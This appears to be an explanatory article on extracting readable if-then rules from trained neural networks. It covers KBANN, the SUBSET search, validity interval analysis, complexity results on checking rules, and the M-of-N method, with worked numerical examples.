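# Extracting symbolic rules from trained neural networks: the subset, M-of-N and X2R methods and how they are compared

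## Neural network weights and the rules drawn from them

Rule extraction restates some or all of a trained neural network's behaviour as if-then rules that a person can read. A network stores what it has learned as numbers, often thousands of them, and nobody can tell from these why one case gets the answer "yes" and another "no". The first extraction method appeared in 1988 and many more followed in the 1990s. The field then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks had declined. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found renewed interest in recent years, although most of the methods suit small networks with few layers.

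People usually extract rules from a network to check it before relying on it. *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Diederich, 2008) lists air traffic control, power plants and surgery as fields where users need to be able to inspect a system's internal states. An experienced user can sometimes use the rules to predict where the network will make mistakes, for instance in a region that the training data barely covered. Extraction partly "decompiles" the network, in Diederich's word, so that engineers can compare the result with a specification, but it does not prove that the network meets it.

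Scientists may also want to learn from a network that has picked up a pattern they missed. Rules can also carry knowledge from one system to another. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, say that it is hard to transfer what one network has learned to a second network, and all but impossible to transfer it directly to a learning program of another kind. A planning program, for example, can use rules but not a list of weights. Someone who wants to understand or copy a network needs rules that agree with it even where it is wrong (fidelity), while someone who only wants good answers needs rules that are right about the world (accuracy).

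### What a unit computes

A network consists of units joined by links. Input units hold the facts of a case, which in the examples below are 1 for true and 0 for false. Output units give the answer, and hidden units lie in between. Every link has a weight, the number by which it multiplies the signal it carries. A unit adds up the weighted signals that reach it, subtracts its bias, and passes the difference through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

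net input = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (net input − bias)))

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations of the units at the other ends of the links, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and s, which is usually 1, sets how steep the curve is. Most software today adds the bias instead of subtracting it, which only changes the bias's sign. The activation is above one half when the net input is greater than the bias and below one half when it is less.

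For example, a unit A might have a bias of 10 and links from four inputs. The links from B, C and D each have weight 4, and the link from E has weight −4.

| Inputs that are true | Net input | Net input less bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | 12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| B, C, D, E | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| B, C | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| B | 4 | −6 | 0.002 |
| E | −4 | −14 | under 0.000001 |

The four inputs have sixteen possible combinations, and only the one in the first row raises the net input above the bias. So the unit behaves much like the rule "if B and C and D and not E, then A".

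The unit only approximates the rule, because its activations are 0.88 and 0.12 rather than 1 and 0. A steeper curve brings them much closer to those values. With s set to 5, they become 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the unit is effectively a switch. Towell and Shavlik rely on this when they assume that every unit in a trained network is either nearly fully active or nearly inactive. They consider this a mild assumption, though Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, describes a bridge-bidding network in which some hidden units were "hard" in this sense and others were "soft".

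When units are either on or off, each link carries its whole weight or nothing, so rules can be found from the weights and the bias alone. A rule for a unit is a set of conditions under which the net input must exceed the bias, whatever the other links carry. In the example, B, C and D together supply 12, which exceeds the bias of 10. If E is also true, however, it reduces the net input to 8, so the rule must require E to be false.

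The signs of the weights also reduce the number of possible rules. Activations are never negative, so an input with a positive weight can only push the unit towards being active, and an input with a negative weight can only push it away. An extractor therefore never has to consider "not B" or "E" as a condition for A. For a unit with ten links, each input could appear in a rule as itself, appear negated, or be absent, which makes 3¹⁰ or 59,049 combinations. Using the sign of each weight to exclude one of the two forms leaves 2¹⁰ or 1,024.

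Small weights can add up to change a unit's output. Suppose that unit A also had ten links of weight −0.3. In the first row of the table, the net input exceeds the bias by 2, so no single one of these links could change the result, but seven together subtract 2.1 and turn the unit off. A readable rule would leave out all ten and would therefore predict that A is active in some cases where it is inactive. Towell and Shavlik accept that extracted rules will make errors of this sort in both directions, because the only sure way to avoid them is to copy out the unit with all its links, which makes nothing easier to read.

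### The forms that rules take

The rule for unit A is a *conjunctive rule*, which applies only when all its conditions, called antecedents, are true. One such rule rarely describes a whole unit or network. Most extraction methods produce a set of alternative rules with the same conclusion, any one of which is enough to reach it. If the set contains both "if B then A" and "if B and C then A", the second rule is *subsumed* and can be removed, because the first covers every case to which the second applies.

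An *M-of-N rule* applies when at least M of its N antecedents are true. This form suits neural networks because a unit with equal weights computes an M-of-N rule. Suppose a unit has three inputs, each with a weight of 4. If the bias is 10, all three inputs must be true ("and"). If the bias is 6, any two are enough ("2 of 3"), and if it is 2, any one is enough ("or"). Towell and Shavlik lose no generality by searching for M-of-N rules, because a conjunctive rule is the case where M equals N, and a set of single-antecedent alternatives is the case where M is 1.

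Any M-of-N rule can be rewritten as a set of conjunctive rules, but the set can be large. "2 of {B, C, D}" becomes the three rules "B and C", "B and D" and "C and D". The number of rules is the number of ways of choosing M things from N, so "5 of 10" becomes 252 rules with five antecedents each, and a reader would have some difficulty recognising the single idea behind them. However, if rules are simply counted, an M-of-N rule looks as simple as a conjunctive one, and it is not obvious that people find it so.

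The rules so far can stand in any order. An *ordered list* is different: the user tries the rules from the top, stops at the first that applies, and falls back on a *default rule* if none does. Unit A could be described this way:

1. If E, then not A.
2. If B and C and D, then A.
3. Otherwise, not A.

The second rule is shorter than the conjunctive rule given earlier because it leaves out E. It can do this only because it is applied after the first rule has failed. If the two rules were swapped, a case in which all four inputs are true would get the answer A, which is wrong. Such *order-sensitive* rules save space, but someone who reads one in isolation may misread it, and the further down the list a rule is, the more earlier failures the reader has to keep in mind. According to Diederich, rules extracted from neural networks are rarely applied in sequence; each can usually be read independently,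 and they may overlap.

All these forms need conditions that are true or false. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that most extraction methods require discrete inputs and outputs, so a continuous quantity such as age or blood pressure must first be discretised, or divided into a few intervals. They also list rules built on weighted sums of inputs and "fuzzy" rules with terms such as "high" and "low", but the subset, M-of-N and X2R methods are not designed to produce either kind.

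### Networks built from rules

Rules are easier to extract from a network that was built from rules. KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) is a program that builds such networks. Geoffrey Towell, Jude Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier presented it in 1990, while their group at the University of Wisconsin was working on recognizing genes in DNA. In *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, Shavlik (1994) describes the plan as a cycle of inserting approximately correct rules into a network, refining the network with examples, and extracting better rules.

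*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) sets out a fixed correspondence for translating rules into a network. Known facts become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and final conclusions become output units. KBANN puts a heavily weighted link between each conclusion and each antecedent it depends on. The starting rules must not contain variables ("if *x* is the parent of *y*…") or be circular.

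Shavlik's example has three rules:

- a if b and c
- b if d and e and f
- c if f and g

The conclusion *a* becomes the output unit, *b* and *c* become hidden units, and *d*, *e*, *f* and *g* become inputs. KBANN usually gives a heavy link the weight 4, or −4 if the antecedent is negated. It sets the bias of a conjunctive unit half a link's weight below the total the unit receives when all its antecedents hold, so *b* gets a bias of 10 and *a* and *c* get 6 each. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

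When a conclusion can follow from more than one rule, KBANN gives each rule its own hidden unit and lets any of these units activate the conclusion. Suppose that Y follows either from facts 1, 2 and 3 or from facts 4, 5, 6 and 7. If all seven facts fed straight into Y with equal weights, the bias would have to be less than three times that weight for the first rule to activate Y. Facts 1, 3, 4 and 7 together would then also activate Y, because they supply four times the weight, even though neither rule applies.

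At this point the network only reproduces the rules, including their mistakes. So that training can correct them, KBANN adds inputs that are not in the rules but that an expert thinks are relevant. It then adds links of weight zero so that every unit is connected to all the units one level below it. Shavlik's example has one extra input, *h*. The two hidden units now have ten incoming links in total, five with large weights from the rules and five added with weight zero. Finally, KBANN makes tiny random changes to all the weights and biases. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, then compares the network's outputs with the correct ones and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

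The units of a network built from rules start with activations near 0 or 1, which affects training. With the usual squared error, the adjustment to an output unit is proportional to activation × (1 − activation). This factor is 0.25 for a unit at 0.5 but only about 0.001 for a unit at 0.001 that should be at 1, so the worst errors get almost no correction. Shavlik recommends using cross-entropy as the error measure instead, because the factor then cancels out.

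Suppose *c* also depends on *h* in the training examples. Training might raise the weight from *h* to *c* from near zero to 3.9 and the bias of *c* from 6 to 9.8. Together, *f* and *g* supply only 8, which is no longer enough, so the rule for the unit becomes "c if f and g and h". The extractor can call the unit *c* because it represented *c* from the beginning. In a network with random starting weights, the same unit would be "hidden unit 2", and a rule about it would mean nothing to a biologist. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, who published an early extraction method in 1988, had no starting rules to take names from, so they looked for rules that led directly from inputs to outputs.

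The units' names are accurate only if training leaves the units' meanings mostly unchanged. Towell and Shavlik inspected their trained networks and found the meanings usually quite stable, but acknowledged earlier work suggesting that this might not hold in general. Backpropagation does nothing to preserve these meanings, so if training spreads the concept *c* over several units, the label stays on one of them and the extracted rule is misleading. Shavlik mentions one safeguard, letting weights drift back towards their starting values during training instead of towards zero, as was common practice, so that a unit's meaning changes only when needed to fit the examples.

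Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, extracted modified versions of the starting rules and rules describing features the network had constructed for itself. The rules for these new features have no ready names, so somebody has to interpret them. KBANN networks are good at discarding irrelevant parts of a set of rules, but they are known to be less good at making up for missing rules, because a set with too few rules produces a network with too few units.

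### Decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic methods

By the mid-1990s there were enough extraction methods to need a classification. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed one in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, and most later surveys have followed it. It compares methods by the form of their rules, the quality of those rules, the computation required, and how far the method depends on a special kind of network or training. Its best-known criterion is what they called translucency, the degree to which a method uses the network's internal structure.

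A *decompositional* method extracts rules for each hidden and output unit separately, then combines them. From the network above it would obtain "a if b and c", "b if d and e and f" and "c if f and g and h", and substitution would give "a if d and e and f and g and h". Combining the rules can compound errors, since a slightly wrong rule for *c* affects every rule that uses *c*. Decompositional methods are also limited to particular types of network. *NN2Rules* (2022) states that the existing ones assume a single hidden layer of units with S-shaped activation functions.

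A *pedagogical* method treats the network as a black box. It feeds in cases, records the outputs, and looks for rules that reproduce them. The best-known example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN queries the network and builds a decision tree, a branching sequence of tests, from the outputs. Because it uses only inputs and outputs, the same procedure works on networks of any design and on other kinds of classifier. Extraction can still be slow. Diederich cites a proof by Mostefa Golea that an earlier extraction algorithm by Craven and Shavlik can take more than polynomial time in the worst case, meaning that no fixed power of the problem's size bounds its running time.

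*Eclectic* methods combine the two approaches. They examine the units or weights inside the network but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

The subset method is decompositional, and *X-TREPAN* (2015) uses it as the example of that class. The method goes through the units one at a time and searches for sets of incoming links whose combined weights exceed the bias. The M-of-N method is also decompositional because it produces a rule for each hidden and output unit from that unit's weights. It is a less pure case because it also changes the network by averaging similar weights, using the training examples to decide which links to drop, and retraining the biases.

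X2R can be part of either a pedagogical or a decompositional method. It generates rules from a table of discrete cases, with one row for each case and a column for the class, and does not use a network's weights. If the classes come from hospital records, X2R produces rules about patients without any network. It extracts rules from a network only when the network supplies the table. If the table pairs the network's inputs with its outputs, the procedure is pedagogical. The table can also record the activations of the hidden units, after discretisation has reduced values such as 0.03, 0.07 and 0.96 to "low" and "high". X2R can then find rules from the hidden units to the outputs, and use another table to find rules from the inputs to the hidden units, which makes the whole procedure decompositional.

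## The subset method: searching for sufficient sets of inputs

The subset method searches each unit's incoming links for sets whose total weight exceeds the bias. It dates from the late 1980s, when several researchers were building medical expert systems (programs that give specialist advice) out of neural networks and needed a way to explain the advice.

Stephen Gallant's diagnosis system could explain single decisions. As Baron describes it, the system represented true as 1, false as −1 and unknown as 0. To explain why a unit was true, it listed the inputs that pushed the unit that way and added them to a rule, largest weight first, until the weights in the rule added up to more than all those left out. Suppose the weights are 5, 4, 2 and 1. The first input is not enough, because the other three add up to 7. The first two add up to 9 and the other two to 3, so the remaining inputs cannot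 change the answer and the rule needs only two antecedents. Doctors judged Gallant's rules reasonable. Sorting the weights takes very little time, but it yields one rule for one case, and a full description of the unit needs all of its rules.

In *Medical diagnostic expert system based on PDP model*, Saito and Nakano (1988) trained a network on data from 300 patients, and it diagnosed almost as well as an expert system built from rules. They then compared what the network had learned with doctors' knowledge, and proposed ways to extract rules from the network and use them to confirm a diagnosis.

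Three years later LiMin Fu published the KT algorithm, part of the Knowledgetron system. In *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, Fu (1991) applied it to networks with one or more layers of links and tested it on detecting wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, with infrared sensors.

The name "subset" comes from Towell and Shavlik, who saw that these algorithms had the same core and wrote their own version, SUBSET. They considered such algorithms the state of the art, but they built SUBSET as a "straw man" to compare with their M-of-N method. Their comparisons therefore tested M-of-N against a program they had written themselves, and the earlier programs might have done better or worse.

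### How SUBSET finds the rules for a unit

A set of antecedents is sufficient if it keeps the net input above the bias in the worst case. In the worst case, every input with a positive weight that the rule does not mention is false, and every input with a negative weight that the rule does not mention is true. The test is therefore:

(positive weights in the rule) − (sizes of the negative weights left out of the rule) > bias

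SUBSET splits the search for such sets into two parts, one for the positive links and one for the negative links:

1. Find sets of positive links whose weights add up to more than the bias.
2. For each of these sets, subtract the bias from the total to get the excess. Then find the smallest sets of negative links whose weights add up to more than the excess, since any of these can turn the unit off again.
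3. Write a rule for each positive set. The unit is active if every input in the positive set is true and no cancelling set is completely true.
4. Remove subsumed rules.

Unit A from the previous section has weights of 4 from B, C and D and −4 from E. If we lower its bias from 10 to 6, no single input's weight exceeds the new bias, but the combined weight of any two of B, C and D does.

| Positive set | Total weight | Excess over the bias | Can E cancel it? | Rule for A |
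|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | 8 | 2 | Yes | B and C and not E |
| B, D | 8 | 2 | Yes | B and D and not E |
| C, D | 8 | 2 | Yes | C and D and not E |
| B, C, D | 12 | 6 | No | B and C and D |

The last row is needed even though B and C already exceed the bias without D. When all three inputs are true, the total exceeds the bias even if E is also true, so this rule covers a case that the other three miss. SUBSET therefore cannot stop at the smallest positive sets, which makes the search longer.

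A simpler version of the method applies the worst-case test to every combination in order of size. For this unit, it finds the same four rules and then a fifth, "B and C and D and not E", which it removes because "B and C and D" subsumes it.

The four rules are equivalent to a single M-of-N rule, "3 of {B, C, D, not E}". A true E subtracts 4 from the net input, which is the same as starting from −4 and adding 4 when E is false. The net input is therefore four times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and "not E", minus 4. It exceeds 6 only when at least three of them are true. Towell and Shavlik use this example to show that SUBSET's rules can make a unit's structure hard to see even when they describe the unit perfectly.

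With more than one negative link, the rules become harder to write. Suppose that A also has links of weight −1 from F and −1.5 from G. The set {B, C} has an excess of 2, so E can cancel it alone, and F and G can cancel it together but not separately. The rule has to be "B and C, and not E, and not both F and G", which is no longer a plain list of antecedents. SUBSET deals with this by inventing an extra term, Z:

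- If E, then Z.
- If F and G, then Z.
- If B and C and not Z, then A.

Each positive set gets its own Z. If SUBSET keeps at most 10 positive sets for a unit and at most 10 cancelling sets for each, it can write up to 10 × (1 + 10) = 110 rules for that unit. Many of these rules define terms that have no meaning outside the rule that uses them.

All the rules so far conclude that the unit is active, and Fu calls them confirming rules. The KT algorithm also extracts disconfirming rules, which conclude that the unit is inactive. With the original four links, A is inactive whenever at least two of its four helpful conditions fail, so it has six disconfirming rules, such as "if E and not B, then not A". These rules are useful for explaining why a patient did not get a diagnosis. They also help when the search is incomplete, because if a program has only confirming rules and none of them applies,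 the unit may be inactive or the program may have missed a rule.

### Why the number of rules explodes

The method works well on a unit with four links, but the number of possible combinations doubles with every link added. Consider a unit with 20 links of equal weight that becomes active when any 10 of its inputs are true. Every choice of 10 inputs is a separate rule, and no rule subsumes another. The number of rules is

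20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

and each has ten antecedents. A search in order of size tests 431,909 smaller sets before it finds the first rule. With 30 links and a threshold of 15, the number of rules passes 155 million.

A faster search would not help much, because the list of rules is itself too long. A unit with 20 inputs can need as many as 184,756 rules, the maximum given by Sperner's theorem on collections of sets in which no set contains another. Real units are often easier. If one input has a weight greater than the bias and nothing opposes it, a rule with that single antecedent is enough, and all larger sets containing it are redundant. The list grows long when many moderate weights are similar in size. In that situation "10 of 20" describes the unit exactly, so the M-of-N method groups similar weights before it writes any rules.

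In the first short account of SUBSET, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that the full search would reproduce a network's behaviour but was impossible to carry out. In *Improvements in supervised BRAINNE* (1998), Dillon, Hossain and colleagues describe the methods of Saito and Nakano, Fu, and Towell and Shavlik as searches that grow exponentially with the number of features. This seems to contradict the abstract of Fu's *Translating neural networks into rule-based expert systems* (1991), which reports a mathematical demonstration that Knowledgetron's algorithm is tractable. Both statements can be true if the algorithm limits the search, for instance by considering only short rules. The number of sets with at most four members grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of links, not exponentially.

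### Limits on the search and what they cost

Every working version of the method therefore leaves out some combinations. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four antecedents in a rule. Towell and Shavlik nevertheless comment that the method "may drown researchers in a sea of rules". They report that, even with this limit, Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. If the other outputs needed as many, the whole network would have needed more than 9,000.

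A cap can also remove the rules that matter. For the unit with 20 equal weights, a cap of four reduces the search to 6,195 sets, but none of them is sufficient. The extractor would find no rules, and a reader would conclude that the unit is never active. The right cap depends on the problem and cannot be known in advance. For one of their two DNA problems, Towell and Shavlik estimated that the lowest safe cap could still require considering more than 100,000 sets.

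SUBSET limits the number of rules instead of their length. It uses branch and bound, a search that builds a set one link at a time and abandons it once the remaining links cannot bring the total above the bias. This saves a lot of time when few sets are sufficient but much less when many are, so SUBSET also stops after finding a fixed number of positive sets for each unit and a fixed number of cancelling sets for each positive set.

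These two limits cause opposite errors. If SUBSET stops before finding all the positive sets, the rules miss some cases in which the unit is active. If it stops before finding all the cancelling sets, the rules make the unit active in cases where the network turns it off. In the original example, a search that missed E would produce "if B and C, then A", which is wrong whenever E is true and D is false. A reader cannot tell from the rules alone which kind of error they contain.

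Towell and Shavlik chose limits that gave about 300 rules for each DNA problem. They point out that many handwritten expert systems are larger, so a patient expert could in principle work through the list. But matching the network more closely would have required many more rules, and the truncated sets were clearly less accurate than the networks they came from. The 1991 paper adds that SUBSET's rules tend to be repetitive and hard to interpret.

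BRAINNE, a method that Sabrina Sestito and Tharam Dillon developed from 1989 onwards, avoids the search by ranking the inputs. It trains a network that receives the correct outputs as additional inputs. If an ordinary input *a* has almost the same weights to the hidden units as the additional input *b*, BRAINNE treats *a* as evidence for the output *b*. It measures the difference as

Σⱼ (W_bj − W_aj)²

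where W_aj and W_bj are the weights from *a* and *b* to hidden unit *j*. It multiplies this by a measure of how irrelevant the input is, which comes from a second network, then sorts the results. The rule's antecedents are the inputs below a clear gap in the list, where one value is two or three times the next.

BRAINNE's ranking of inputs takes far less searching than SUBSET, but it does not guarantee that the chosen inputs are sufficient to produce the output. It also yields only one conjunctive rule for each output. When an output needs several rules, BRAINNE has to divide the training examples into groups and train a modified network after every division. Dillon and colleagues added a layer that sorts the examples into clusters to avoid this retraining.

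### Units that are neither on nor off

Even a complete search assumes that units are either on or off. This assumption is safe for links from the inputs, but it may fail for links from hidden units.

Suppose that hidden units B and C have an activation of 0.7, while D and E are at 0. If activations are rounded to true or false, B and C count as true, and the rule "B and C and not E" makes A active. In the network, B and C supply 4 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.7 = 5.6, which is below the bias of 6. A's activation is only 0.40, so the rule gives the wrong answer. The opposite error can occur when ten hidden units at 0.2, each with a link of weight 4, supply a total of 8 and turn on a unit with a bias of 6, although all ten count as false.

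The steeper activation function that Towell and Shavlik suggest makes the rule correct here, but only by changing the network's answer. If the curve is five times as steep, B and C rise from 0.7 to about 0.99. They then supply nearly 7.9, and A, which was inactive, becomes active. The rule is still wrong for the original network, so the change helps only if the steeper network replaces it.

The more the weights exceed the bias, the further a unit's activation can be from 0 or 1 before the rule fails. With B and C at 0.9 and E at 0.1, the net input is at least 7.2 − 0.4 = 6.8, and the rule holds. With B and C at 0.8 and E at 0.2, it may be as low as 5.6, and the rule can fail. An extractor could calculate this margin for every rule and compare it with the hidden units' activations on the training examples. This would show which rules are fragile, but only for the kinds of cases in those examples.

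### Validity interval analysis

Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, dropped the assumption. Thrun objected that in many networks a concept is spread over several hidden units, none of which has a clear meaning of its own. Designing networks so that each unit has a clear meaning would exclude most networks already in use and might sacrifice the representations that help networks handle new cases.

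Thrun's method, validity interval analysis, tests a proposed rule by assuming it is false and looking for a contradiction. It gives each unit an interval within which its activation must lie. The rule's conditions set the input intervals, and the opposite of its conclusion sets the output interval. Every hidden unit starts with the full range from 0 to 1.

The analysis then narrows these intervals, one layer of links at a time. Because the logistic curve always rises, an interval for a unit's activation corresponds to exactly one interval for its net input. The net input is a weighted sum, so limits on it are linear constraints on the activations in the layer below. Linear programming finds the highest or lowest value that a weighted sum can take under such constraints. The analysis uses it to tighten the bounds for the upper layer in a forward phase and for the lower layer in a backward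 phase, and repeats the two phases through the whole network. If the constraints become impossible to satisfy, no input can meet the rule's conditions and get the opposite answer, which proves the rule.

The rule "if B and C and not E, then A" shows how this works for one layer. A counts as active when its activation is above 0.5. If the rule were false, some case would meet its conditions but give A a net input of 6 or less. If "true" means at least 0.9 and "false" means at most 0.1, however, any case that meets the conditions gives A a net input of at least 6.8. This is a contradiction, so the rule is proved for these definitions.

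Now suppose that "true" means at least 0.7 and "false" means at most 0.3. The net input can be as low as 5.6 − 1.2 = 4.4, and there is no contradiction yet. However, the backward phase can narrow D's interval. With a net input of 6, D's link can contribute at most 1.6, so D's activation cannot be above 0.4. The program passes this bound down to the next layer, where D may turn out never to be that low when B and C are high. If so, the rule is proved.

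The analysis only tests rules, so another method has to propose them. One approach starts from a single case, whose exact values form a very narrow rule, and gradually widens the conditions as long as the proof succeeds. Another starts with a very general rule, such as "every case belongs to this class", and splits it whenever the proof fails. Thrun also suggests taking candidate rules from a decision tree trained on the same data.

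Thrun tried the first approach on a network trained on 8,192 examples to compute the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its five joints. The rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. Under one rule, a position is safe if joint 2 is at no more than 90.5° and joint 3 is at no more than 27.3°. This rule covers 17.1% of all possible joint positions. The search for it started with an upper and a lower limit for each joint and removed eight of the ten limits.

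The rest of the space was much harder to cover. On average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of it, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. (Thrun also writes that 11 rules are enough for more than half, which does not fit these figures.) The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, but each rule describes a box with straight sides, so smaller and smaller boxes are needed near the boundary and no finite number will fill the space. The subset method produces too many rules because it has to list combinations of inputs. Thrun's method avoids that problem but still produces too many rules because the boundary is curved.

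Each of its proofs also requires many runs of linear programming, although Thrun found the speed acceptable in these experiments. The analysis treats each layer of links separately, which makes the intervals wider than necessary, so it can fail to prove a true rule. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that anyone would find a way to turn every network into a compact and accurate set of rules.

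### Sound extraction and the difficulty of checking rules

A method is *sound* if every rule it extracts is true of the network, and *complete* if it finds every such rule. Validity interval analysis is sound but not complete. SUBSET with no limits on its search is both, provided that the units are either on or off, but this search is infeasible for a unit with many inputs.

Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, reduced the search by putting the possible inputs in a partial order. For example, suppose unit A is active when B and C are true and E is false, and that D can only increase its activation. A must then also be active when D is true as well, so an extractor that has tested the first case can skip the second. Similarly, if a case leaves the unit inactive, so does every case ranked below it.

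Garcez and colleagues proved that their algorithm is sound and complete for networks they call regular. Other networks always contain regular parts, so the algorithm extracts rules from each part and combines them in a way that keeps the result sound, though they proved completeness only for regular networks. The ordering cannot shorten the final list when a unit needs 184,756 conjunctive rules, so the algorithm has separate rules for simplifying its output.

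Another option is to change the network instead of the extraction method. *Multi-Channel Parallel Adaptation Theory* (2001) describes CFRule, a network model from which a simple threshold-based procedure can extract rules soundly and completely. The paper tests it on recognising DNA promoters and predicting the outcome of hepatitis. This approach does not help with an ordinary network that has already been trained.

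Checking a rule for one on-or-off unit only requires calculating the worst-case sum given earlier. For whole networks, Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that the task is co-NP-complete. One counterexample is enough to refute a false rule quickly, but no known procedure can quickly confirm every true one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The result holds for both conjunctive and M-of-N rules, in networks of on-or-off units with weights of −1, 0 and 1 and in networks of ReLU units, a common modern type that outputs its net input when this is positive and 0 otherwise. So checking rules is hard in general even if the on-or-off assumption is true.

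Wurm's proof for ReLU networks translates a logic problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values for the variables makes every clause in a formula true, where a clause is a statement such as "x or not y or z". Wurm constructs a network whose output reaches 1 only when every clause is true, so the rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" holds exactly when the formula can never be true. A fast method for checking rules would therefore also solve the logic problem quickly, and no fast method for that problem is known. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun's method had verified them thirty years before. Thrun's networks used logistic units, which Wurm's proof does not cover.

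More recent work describes the search for sufficient sets in terms of *prime implicants*. A prime implicant is a sufficient rule that stops being sufficient if it loses any of its antecedents. For example, "B and C and not E" is a prime implicant of unit A. A complete subset search returns all of a unit's prime implicants once it has removed the subsumed rules. Listing them all can take exponential time, but a shortest one for a given case is easy to find by taking the inputs that currently favour the answer, largest weight first, until the rest can no longer change it, as in Gallant's procedure.

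This shortcut does not extend to whole networks. Audemard and colleagues (2021) compared several kinds of classifier on nine types of question about explanation and verification. For decision trees, an algorithm can answer all nine in polynomial time. Under the usual assumptions about complexity, it can answer none of them that quickly for multilayer networks with true-or-false inputs, or for sets of alternative conjunctive rules, the form that the subset method produces. A person can read any one of these rules, but questions about the whole set may be as hard to answer as questions about the network. Some questions are easier for the rules of a single unit, because no input appears there in both plain and negated form. That advantage can disappear when an extractor substitutes the rules for one layer into the rules for the next.

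## The M-of-N method: grouping similar weights

The M-of-N method treats links with similar weights as interchangeable, which avoids the long lists of rules that a subset search produces. If three links into a unit all have a weight of about 6, any two active links supply about 12, so a rule for the unit only has to specify how many of them are active.

Towell and Shavlik developed the method after noticing M-of-N patterns in SUBSET's output. One of their problems was to recognise promoters, short DNA sequences that switch on a gene. In a shortened rule set for this problem, SUBSET gave twelve rules for one intermediate conclusion, and together they roughly amount to "3 of 7". A single "3 of 7" rule is equivalent to 35 conjunctive rules with three antecedents each. Earlier experiments by other researchers also suggested that neural networks learn M-of-N concepts well.

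### From seven links to one rule

Towell and Shavlik first described the method, which they then called NofM, using the example of a unit with seven incoming links and a bias of 10.9. The links from A, C and F have weights of 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0. Of the links from B, D, E and G, two have a weight of 1.0 and two have a weight of 1.2.

The program first clusters the links. Each link starts in its own group, and the program keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are closer than 0.25. In this example, A, C and F end up in one group and B, D, E and G in another.

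The next step replaces each link's weight with its group's average, which is 6.1 for the first group and 1.1 for the second. The change is tiny in this unit, but such changes can add up in a larger one. If ten active links each had a weight 0.1 above their group's average, averaging would reduce the unit's total input by 1.0.

The third step eliminates groups that do not affect whether the unit is active. It starts by comparing the input a group can supply with the totals that the other links can reach.

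| Active links among A, C and F | Net input with no weak links active | Net input with all four weak links active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 |

The bias of 10.9 falls between 10.5, the total from one strong link and all four weak ones, and 12.2, the total from two strong links alone. The weak links therefore never affect whether the total exceeds the bias, and the program removes all four. Grouping also makes this check much shorter. Seven separate links have 128 combinations of active and inactive, but with two groups the program only counts the active links in each, which leaves 4 × 5 = 20 possibilities.

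The program can seldom remove groups this easily in real networks, so it also tests them on the training examples. It presents each example to the network and sets the input from each group to zero in turn. If this ever switches the receiving unit on or off, the program keeps the group. Otherwise, it removes the group.

This second test can remove a group that matters. If the bias were 10 instead of 10.9, one strong link and all four weak links would supply 10.5 and activate the unit, so the arithmetic would not eliminate the weak links. But if no training example contained that combination, the program would remove them anyway, and the resulting rule would be wrong in three of the 128 possible cases. The test can also remove two groups when only one is unnecessary. If the net input exceeds the bias by 3 and two groups supply 2 each, the unit stays active when one group is removed but not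 when both are. A program that restores one group before it tests the next would remove both.

Averaging and elimination can leave the network with a much higher error rate than it had after training, so in the fourth step the program freezes the weights and retrains the biases to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the last example, lowering the bias by a little more than 1 would make the unit active again. The program also makes the activation function at least five times as steep, so that the units are closer to fully on or off.

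By this point the program has changed the weights, the biases and the activation function. The rules it writes in the fifth step are an exact translation of the altered network (as long as its units are on or off), but they may differ from the network that somebody originally trained. For the seven-link unit, the rule is:

If 6.1 × (number true of A, C and F) > 10.9, then the unit is active.

The last step removes the weights and the threshold where possible. Here, at least two antecedents must be true to activate the unit, so the rule becomes "if 2 of {A, C, F}, then the unit is active". The rule is also exact for the original weights, because any two strong links supply at least 12.0, while one strong link plus all the weak links supplies at most 10.6.

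### Rules that keep their weights

Simplification is harder when more than one group is left. Towell and Shavlik give this example:

If 5.1 × (the number of B, C, D and E that are true) + 3.5 × (the number of X, Y and Z that are true) > 10, then A is true.

The program looks for the smallest combinations that exceed 10.

| True among B, C, D, E | True among X, Y, Z | Total | Rule for A |
|---|---|---|---|
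| 2 | 0 | 10.2 | 2 of {B, C, D, E} |
| 1 | 2 | 12.1 | 1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z} |
| 0 | 3 | 10.5 | X and Y and Z |

These three rules replace 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 conjunctive rules, but they no longer show how far each combination exceeds the threshold. Two antecedents from the first group exceed it by only 0.2. If B and C are hidden units with activations of 0.97, they contribute 9.9, so A stays inactive even though the first rule applies.

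The number of combinations grows with the number of groups. If removing the weights would turn one rule into more than five, the program leaves the rule as it is. The 1991 version kept the weights whenever the scan returned several combinations.

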